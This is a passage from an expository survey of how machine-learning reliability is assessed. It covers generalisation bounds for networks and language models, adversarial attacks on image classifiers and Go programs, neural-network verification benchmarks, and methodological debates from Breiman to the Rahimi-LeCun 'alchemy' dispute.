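Training may still reach only simple models when the labels are real. Many researchers therefore built bounds from properties of the trained network, such as how far its parameters moved from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of these bounds on a five-layer network trained on different amounts of MNIST data. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m to the power −0.43, while the bounds rose roughly as m to the power 0.68, so ten times more data cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 but made the bounds almost five times larger. These runs updated the network after every example, and the bounds scaled better with more data when each update used a larger batch.

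Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to *uniform convergence*, the method behind all of these bounds. It requires training error and true error to be close for every model in a class at once. They prove that it can fail even when the class contains only models that training would return and all of those models are accurate.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and very many noisy ones. Training gives it the right weights on the informative part, plus a residue made of the noise in its training examples. In their set-up, the informative part always contributes 4 points towards the right answer. On a training example, the residue adds about 32 more, because it contains that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the residue, so the residue contributes almost nothing and the classifier is nearly always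 right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the residue's contribution to about −32. The total is then about −28, and the same classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence has to cover an accurate classifier paired with a dataset on which its measured error is 100%. The method allows a fraction δ of datasets to be ignored, but they must be the same datasets for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. If the true error rate is at most ε, the margin is therefore at least 1 − ε.

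They found the same behaviour in a neural network trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as they added training examples. But when they moved every training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, even after training on about 60,000 points.

This argument is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. Its bad datasets make an accurate classifier look terrible, whereas a safety engineer worries about an inaccurate classifier that looks good. The proof would not apply to a bound that limited only the second kind of error, but Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques limit both and are hard to make one-sided. Their proof also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation. *On the Generalization Mystery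 in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that the argument does not conflict with the classical result that learnability requires uniform convergence. That result concerns learning under every possible distribution, while the puzzle about deep learning concerns particular algorithms on particular data.

### Shorter descriptions, smaller penalties

The counting argument divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among the models in H, but the shares can differ. Before seeing the data, engineers can give each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a share P(h) · δ. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for models with a large weight.

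File compression supplies natural weights. If an agreed code describes the model in L bits, and no complete description is the beginning of another, the engineers can set P(h) to 2 to the power −L. The bound becomes

true error rate ≤ training error + √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the raw million-parameter network takes 32 million bits and has a penalty of about 1,490 percentage points. Compressing it to 8,000 bits would reduce the penalty to about 24 points. Compression usually raises the training error somewhat, so the best bound balances training error against the penalty. The code must be fixed in advance, because otherwise anyone could assign a one-bit code to whatever model training produced.

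*PAC-Bayes* (“probably approximately correct” Bayes) bounds extend the idea from one model to a distribution over models. Engineers choose a distribution P over parameter settings before training and another, Q, afterwards. The penalty grows with the *KL divergence* from P to Q, which measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. If many settings near those of the trained network work about equally well, Q can be broad, and specifying a broad Q takes less information than specifying an exact setting.

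### A bound of 16% beside an error of 3%

Dziugaite and Roy used this to obtain what were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters to classify MNIST digits as 0–4 or 5–9. Starting from each trained network, they searched for the distribution Q that gave the lowest bound.

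The bound was 16.1% for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, and ranged from 16% to 22% across all the networks trained on true labels. The measured error of the same randomised networks was about 3%. For training on random labels, the penalty was 135%. Unlike the capacity bounds, this bound distinguishes a network that has learned something from a network that has memorised noise.

The guarantee covers a *stochastic* network, which draws new parameters from the distribution Q for every prediction, rather than the original network. Making the network stochastic and searching for Q raised the measured error of the 600-unit network from 1.8% to 3.4%. The original parameters remained well inside the region Q covers, but the guarantee limits only the average error over that region, so the original network's error could exceed the bound.

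The later paper *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives bounds for some published ImageNet networks without altering them. ResNet-18 has a test error of 30.2% and a bound of 57.9%, while the more accurate Swin Transformer has a test error of 16.4% and a bound of 43.1%. Random guessing among a thousand classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so these bounds are informative, but they are still far too loose to decide whether a product is good enough.

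### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is usually scored in *bits per token*, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that guesses evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens scores 15.62 bits. The formulas above require a score with a maximum, and this one has none because a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

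In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. Because tokens in a text depend on one another, the researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model had to compress extremely well. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch, letting only a small set of numbers vary and storing those numbers at low precision.

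The restricted model's bound was 12.12 bits, against a measured 10.53. The ordinary GPT-2 small scored much better, at 4.35 bits, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous. The bound on how often the restricted model fails to rank the right token first was 96.4%, slightly below the 99.99% error rate of random guessing. The restricted model's text was often ungrammatical, so the nonvacuous guarantee applied to a model of little practical use.

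| Model | Alteration | Measured | Bound | Random guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 600 units | Random parameters, re-tuned for the bound | 3.4% error | 16.1% | 50% | Dziugaite and Roy |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | None | 30.2% error | 57.9% | 99.9% | *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* |
| GPT-2 small, restricted | Trained in compressed form | 10.53 bits | 12.12 bits | 15.62 bits | Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues |
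| GPT-2 small, ordinary | Compressed only for the bound | 4.35 bits | 70.76 bits | 15.62 bits | Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues |

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as an example. They used a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on earlier ones. Dividing by 1.2 trillion tokens allowed much longer model descriptions, so rounding a finished model's parameters to about two bits each was enough. This gave bounds for models that write fluent text. For LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, the bounds were 4.28 bits and a 47.5% rate of wrong first choices.

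The larger LLaMA2-70B got worse bounds, 6.39 bits and 58.3%. At two bits per parameter, the compression formula adds about 6 percentage points to the smaller model's bound and about 20 to the larger model's, and this difference is more than the larger model gains in accuracy.

The token-level theorem also applies only to contexts in the training text. It bounds the average error when a new next token is drawn after each of those contexts, and does not cover the new contexts that users type. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, and that an estimate of the quantity they bound closely tracks accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. That correlation is an experimental result, not part of the proof. The restriction matters less in antibody design, one of their other examples, where biologists start from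 a known sequence and ask the model for changes to it.

### Bounds that improve with size

Developers usually train larger models on more text, with about 20 tokens per parameter in the common *compute-optimal* recipe. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound for models trained this way that depends on three quantities. As models grow, the ratio of parameters to tokens stays roughly constant, while the variation in loss from token to token and the accuracy lost by rounding the parameters both shrink.

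Even after rounding, every parameter takes up bits, whether or not it holds anything learned from the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by its training instead. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained "student" network and the same random numbers. At each step, the student generates numbered batches of text, and a "teacher" network trained on real data picks one so that its choices follow the teacher's own distribution. The student then trains on that batch. The receiver can replay the process from the list of chosen numbers and get the same student, so the list fully describes it. Each choice takes few bits when the student's distribution is already close to the teacher's.

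Compute-optimal language models can be described in about one bit per parameter. The bound Qiu and colleagues use then gives a penalty of about 0.9 bits per token at 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2.9 for a four-bit description, leaving out a term for the variation in loss. Their bounds are tighter than those from an idealised four-bit compression that loses no accuracy, and they tighten further as models get larger. If the trend continued indefinitely, the penalty would vanish.

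The guarantee covers the student network, which only approximates a normally trained model. Calculating the guarantee requires training both networks, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training and would be a serious expense for a large commercial model.

### The fresh test set as a rival

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) calls a test set the most common way to bound a deep network's error. A test set can give a tight bound without any change to the network. Dziugaite and Roy's 10,000 test images place the error rate of the ordinary 600-unit network within half a percentage point of the measured 1.8%, while their bound for an altered version of the network was 16.1%.

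Scarce labelled data weakens generalisation bounds more than it weakens test sets, though scarcity is the usual argument against test sets. The *Primer* gives healthcare as a field where labelled examples can be prohibitively expensive. With 500 training patients and 95% confidence, the compression formula gives a ten-point margin only if the model's description fits in about 10 bits, enough to choose among a thousand simple rules. A test on 150 patients gives the same margin for a network of any size. Bounds also need more data than tests to prove very low error rates. For a rate of one in a billion, even a model that takes only 1,000 bits would have to fit about 700 billion training examples without a mistake, whereas a test would need three billion trials without an error.

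The case for bounds is stronger when test data has to be reused. An AI agent that does machine-learning research may check its ideas against the same validation set hundreds of times, which can lead to adaptive overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), the agent summarises its strategy in a short message, and a second system rebuilds the model from that message without access to the validation data. The number of possible messages limits how much the rebuilt model can overfit to the validation set, however often the agent checked it. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 10,000 validation examples, the standard formula gives a margin of about 23 percentage points. The paper calls its bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

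Neither benchmarks nor mathematical bounds protect against distribution shift. A bound calculated from the hospital records behind Epic's original sepsis model would at best have applied to similar patients, so it could not have predicted the model's poor performance at the University of Michigan. Both methods also cover only the average of whatever loss someone chose to measure, so a language model that averages few bits per token can still give false answers.

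### Bounds as explanations

Defenders of generalisation bounds mostly want an explanation of why a network works, which a test score doesn't give. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) grants that a validation set can always provide a bound on the error, but argues that a good bound would be a scientific theory. It would predict how learning algorithms behave in many conditions and help people design new ones.

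The compression bounds have had some success by this standard. Qiu and colleagues find that, at a fixed level of accuracy, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones, which would help explain why adding parameters does not cause overfitting. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, predicting gradual overfitting from memorisation. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues shuffled the words in their training text and got worse bounds, as expected if the model's compressibility comes from structure in the language.

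*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves that no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained model can be tight across all distributions and algorithms when parameters greatly outnumber examples. A tight bound in this setting therefore has to rely on something specific about the algorithm or the data. Most of the tight bounds apply to an altered version of the trained model. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noisy weights gives a classifier with an excellent bound, but no argument based on uniform convergence can extend that bound to the original classifier.

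The evidence that bounds improve design is weaker. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to minimise a bound, but this roughly doubled the test error, and they wanted a guarantee rather than accuracy. Qiu and colleagues list using their bounds to choose better training methods as future work.

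## Guarantees against worst-case inputs

Test scores and generalisation bounds both concern a system's average performance. A system that does well on average can still fail every time on a few unusual inputs, and an opponent can search for them. Researchers can attack a system to look for such *adversarial inputs*, or try to prove that none exist within a stated set.

### Many tiny changes in the same direction

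The altered school bus image that AlexNet labelled an ostrich comes from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Some of the paper's altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 colour values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If every value changes by one brightness level in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.4. If every value changes by one level in whichever direction raises the total, the total moves by about 150. Real networks are more complicated, but the same thing can happen in them. Engineers who add random noise to their test images may see no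 errors, while an attacker who picks the direction of each change causes one every time.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Image classifiers also make many ordinary mistakes, so the problem might disappear as systems improve. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo judges positions with a neural network and searches possible continuations before each move. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

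Researchers trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Training the first version took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this and trained a new attacker. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when the patched KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched KataGo with ten million visits, it won 72% of games.

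The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. KataGo's record against strong opponents was genuine, but it did not reveal this weakness because those opponents did not create such positions.

While training, the attackers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, an advantage most opponents lack. But their strategy also worked against other Go programs they had never trained on, and human experts learned to use it, unaided, to beat several of these programs.

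### Three repairs and their new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs to KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already made the first by starting a small share of training games from hand-written positions that contained the trap. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training a defender against the latest attacker, then a new attacker against that defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

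| Repair | New attacker | Visits per move for the repaired program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions (December 2023 version) | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on trap positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
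| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | An adapted version of the original | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs stopped the attacks they were built to stop. The program trained on trap positions never lost to the original attacker, and the ninth-round defender usually beat all eight earlier attackers. An evaluator who tested that defender only against those eight would have concluded that it was nearly safe. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used for the defender. Its low win rate at 4,096 visits still shows that the repair made attacks harder.

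The vision transformer was both an attempted repair and a test of an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. The transformer program reached professional strength but was also vulnerable to the ring attack. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, even though that attacker had never played it before. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. They suspect training by self-play, in which a program only plays against an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

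"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" leaves open the possibility of a robust Go program. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Over the nine rounds of attack and defense, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

### What a failed attack shows

Defences for image classifiers have a similar record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Each came with experiments suggesting it could withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven relied on an effect that confuses standard attack methods without removing the adversarial inputs. The researchers designed attacks for each of these seven defences and defeated six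 completely and one partly.

The original experiments had measured how well particular attacks worked. When an attack fails, either no input can defeat the defence or the attack is too weak to find one, and the score is the same in both cases. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by designing new attacks for each defence with full knowledge of how it works, but someone may later find a better attack. The same doubt applies to defences for language models.

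The doubt runs in only one direction. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every permitted change. An attack can miss adversarial inputs, so it gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. A proof can fail on a network that is in fact robust, so the share of images with a proof, called *certified accuracy*, gives a lower limit:

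certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ ordinary accuracy

### Interval bounds worked by hand

The simplest way to obtain a proof is *interval bound propagation*. It replaces each number in the network with a range certain to contain it and carries these ranges forward layer by layer.

Take a toy detector with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Each neuron adds or subtracts the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero:

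h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

The detector answers "pedestrian" if the score is above zero. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the neurons give 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. h₁ lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.
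3. h₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
4. The score is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The lowest possible score is above zero, so the detector classifies every input in the set as "pedestrian". The calculation took a few additions, even though the set contains infinitely many inputs.

The range is wider than it needs to be. The score could fall to 0.6 only if h₁ were at its lowest, which requires x₁ = 0.9, while h₂ was at its highest, which requires x₁ = 1.1. Since x₁ cannot have both values at once, the true minimum is 0.8. This slack can cause a proof to fail. If each input may change by 0.3, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.1, so the lowest score the method can guarantee is −0.2. The true minimum is 0.4, so the detector is robust but the method cannot prove it.

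Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe this as the usual trade-off in automatic program analysis. A method is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Sound methods that overestimate the range of possible behaviour stay fast, but they raise false alarms about correct programs.

Splitting the problem into cases can remove a false alarm. In the example, x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3. If x₁ is between 0.7 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.8. If x₁ is between 1 and 1.3, h₁ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 1.1. The score is therefore at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves the property for the whole set.

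This approach is called *branch and bound*. For larger networks, verifiers often split on whether a neuron's output is zero, and each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most of them together.

The leading verifiers combine branch and bound with tighter bounds than plain intervals, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main part of the competition. A deliberately simple entry that computes similar bounds but does not use branch and bound proved 544.

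### Certifying with random noise

*Randomised smoothing* avoids following the calculation through the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns an existing classifier into a new one in two steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
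2. Run the original classifier on each copy and return the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any altered image within a distance R of the original, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

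The formula holds because an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. If the image moves a distance d, p_A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and p_B can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The leading class stays ahead until these two bounds are equal, and solving for d gives R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two positions on the bell curve are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could move one value across that whole range, a distance of 1, without changing the answer. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input equally, the guarantee covers a change of less than one brightness level out of 255 in each value.

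Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from samples. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike an interval proof. Using 100,000 copies would take more than 300 times the computation and raise the radius only to about 2.0, even if every copy got the same answer.

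Smoothing works with a network of any size or design because it uses only the network's outputs. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of ImageNet test images within a distance of 0.5. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A but also makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, so a carmaker relying on it would have to run the network many times for every camera image.

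### Certified accuracy and the computing it takes

One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows what current certificates achieve on small images. Its designer trained six networks with a method intended to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and TinyImageNet has 200. The permitted change is how many brightness levels, out of 255, each colour value may move.

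| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | No counterexample found | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 35.9% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.2% | 30.2% | 27.8% |
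| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.9% | 32.4% | 28.4% |

The "no counterexample found" column includes both the images the verifier certified and those on which it ran out of time. An experimenter relying on this search alone would report this figure as the robust accuracy, but a stronger attack could lower it. The first network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

Certification greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The best CIFAR-10 network in Recht and colleagues' comparison scored 98.4% on the original test set, while the networks trained to withstand eight levels of change scored about 57%. A customer who faces no attackers would give up much of the product's usefulness for a guarantee of little value to them.

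Computing time also limits what researchers can prove. With two levels of change, the wide network on CIFAR-10 might be more robust than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wide network's images. At 1,000 seconds each, those 1,433 failed attempts used more than 16 days of computing, even though CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Failed attempts across all six networks used about 35 days.

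The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. These covered changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per property. Much smaller networks can be harder. Three traffic-sign classifiers had between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and limited most of their internal numbers to 1 or −1. No verifier proved any of the 45 properties set for them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, although the classifiers had scored between 81.5% and 96.5% on ordinary German traffic signs.

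These results do not extend to the largest current models. The National Academies describe verification as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models and consider it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models.

### Errors in the proof software

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition returned at least one result that the organisers marked incorrect or unsupported. The winner had one such result among more than 3,000, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Not all of these were false proofs, since a tool can also submit an invalid counterexample.

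The competition's organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 robustness properties for small vision transformers, one tool reported proofs of all 200, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial changes, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether the other 77 proofs are correct. Requiring each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check would settle such cases, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

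Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results. If the score for "pedestrian" is barely above the score for "no pedestrian", rounding can reverse their order, and the outcome may depend on the processor or software version. Urban and Miné conclude from current aviation practice that methods for safety-critical software should account for rounding and remain sound.

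### Fog lies outside the set

Ordinary weather can take an image far outside the set a proof covers. A carmaker might certify its pedestrian detector for changes of up to eight brightness levels, but fog can brighten a dark coat from level 40 to level 140.

Enlarging the set to include fog does not work. If every value could change by 128 levels out of 255, the set around every photograph would include a uniform grey image. Certifying a photograph of a pedestrian would require the detector to output "pedestrian" on the grey image, and certifying a photograph of an empty road would require it to output "no pedestrian" on the same image, so no detector could be certified on both. The permitted set needs to include foggy streets but exclude uniform grey images, which requires a mathematical description of fog.

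The same difficulty limits sets that describe physical changes. One competition benchmark permits movements of the camera in a room instead of separate changes to each pixel. This is closer to what a robot would encounter, but the example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

The National Academies see promise in having a second network learn the description of the inputs. Engineers train this network, called a *generator*, to turn a few numbers into an image, then join it to the network under test and verify the two as one. In a competition benchmark built this way, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from the car behind. Each property requires the tested network's estimate of the distance to stay close to the distance given to the generator. Verifiers proved 8 of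 the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

Such a proof covers every image the generator produces from the permitted numbers, including images that differ in thousands of pixels at once. But if the generator draws fog badly, the proof covers only that inaccurate fog. A generator trained only on cars and vans also cannot produce a kind of vehicle invented after engineers collected its training data. The specification therefore still differs from the world wherever the generator does, and engineers can examine those differences only by testing.

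### Aircraft that avoid each other

Defenders of verification reply that a narrow property can still be worth proving. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The version that researchers verify consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five possible instructions.

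Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can state what the network should do in terms they already use. *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), introduced ten such properties. Under one of them, the network must not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one. Unlike a pixel property, this covers a whole class of encounters. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of the five inputs would take ten billion runs and still leave the inputs between those values untested.

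The competition checks 186 combinations of a network and a property. In 2026 three verifiers settled all of them, with a limit of under two minutes for each combination. Early attempts had taken up to several days, and some had never finished. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. For each failure, a verifier produced an exact encounter for engineers to study. Some of the 47 failures may have occurred because the property does not suit that network, since the competition applies four of the ten properties to all 45 networks.

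The proofs rule out specific mistakes by one component, which narrows the search for the cause when something goes wrong. They do not show that the aircraft will avoid each other, because a sensor could report the wrong distance, the pilot could ignore the advice, or the ten properties could leave out a dangerous kind of encounter.

Aviation already relies on equally narrow proofs. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, a tool that checks conventional flight software of up to a few million lines for errors such as invalid arithmetic or reading from the wrong part of memory. Passing this check doesn't show that the software steers the aircraft well. Even so, the international standard for aviation software has allowed sound formal methods to count towards certification since the 2010s, and manufacturers use them to supplement or replace some tests.

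## The argument over method among machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning research has no equivalent of aviation's certification standard, so researchers have to decide among themselves what counts as good evidence for a method. Most agree that test scores are useful but disagree about whether a high score is enough without an explanation for it.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman spent 13 years as a consultant, working on problems such as predicting ozone levels, before he joined the University of California, Berkeley. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his profession into two cultures. Statisticians in the first, by his estimate 98% of the profession, assume a formula for how nature produces the data and estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat that process as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts well, and judge it by its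 accuracy on held-out cases, as benchmark competitors do.

Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from an assumed model describe the model, and are wrong about nature if the model represents it poorly. Standard tests often fail to detect a poor model. When he simulated seven-dimensional data with curved relationships, they did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

One of Breiman's examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, lowered this only to 17.4%, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. A model with just those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then tried a random forest, which combines the predictions of many partly random decision trees by majority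 vote. Its error rate was 12.3%, and it identified variables 12 and 17 as important. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. He concluded that a model has to predict well before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about causes. The forest misclassified only about eight fewer patients than logistic regression did, so the example illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

He saw value in theory. He credited Vladimir Vapnik's bounds on error for unseen data with leading to support vector machines, and he complained that no theory explained why *boosting*, another way of combining many models, worked so well.

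Other statisticians replied in the journal. David Cox answered that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. No test set can settle that question, because nobody has data collected under the reduced rate. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Brad Efron of Stanford warned that experiments without theory tend to follow fashion. New methods always look better than old ones, he wrote, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the old ones.

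### The alchemy dispute

By 2017 Breiman's second culture dominated machine learning, and the complaint now came from inside it. That December, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of Berkeley, who later led the rebuilding of the ImageNet test set, won a test-of-time award for an earlier paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made some useful discoveries without understanding them. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi wrote that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but he thought artificial intelligence had become too important to society to develop that way.

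Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, because theorists rarely take up a complicated subject until it has practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared those researchers to someone looking under a streetlight for car keys lost somewhere else.

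Much of this reply answers a demand that Rahimi and Recht had not made. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that rigour meant above all "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that explain puzzling results, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score rises, but they did not ask anyone to invent less. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that the problem lay in teaching. Experts who have run many experiments develop good intuitions, but newcomers see only whole systems that seem to work by magic. He agreed that trial and error speeds up research and fixes immediate problems. He also said that Moritz Hardt, who defends benchmarks, had already given him the same advice as LeCun, to fix the situation himself.

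The addendum describes one problem with not knowing why a method works. Practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual training algorithm can train it. A new algorithm that reduces training error faster may then give worse test results, because practitioners selected the designs to suit the old one. Comparing the two algorithms on those designs shows little about which is better in general.

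Rahimi and Recht also corrected one of their own examples. Their talk had argued that training methods are fragile, citing a training run that failed after a tiny change in rounding. A colleague traced the failure to a software bug. The change had rounded one setting of Adam, a popular training algorithm, from 0.999 to 1, which led to divisions by zero. The bug did not affect their two other examples, where changing the order in which a computer added numbers led training to very different solutions.

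*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist's blog post, accepted LeCun's point for people with a practical goal. For people whose goal is understanding, it defended starting with problems that existing theory can handle and extending the theory from there.

### Did the demand for proof hold neural networks back?

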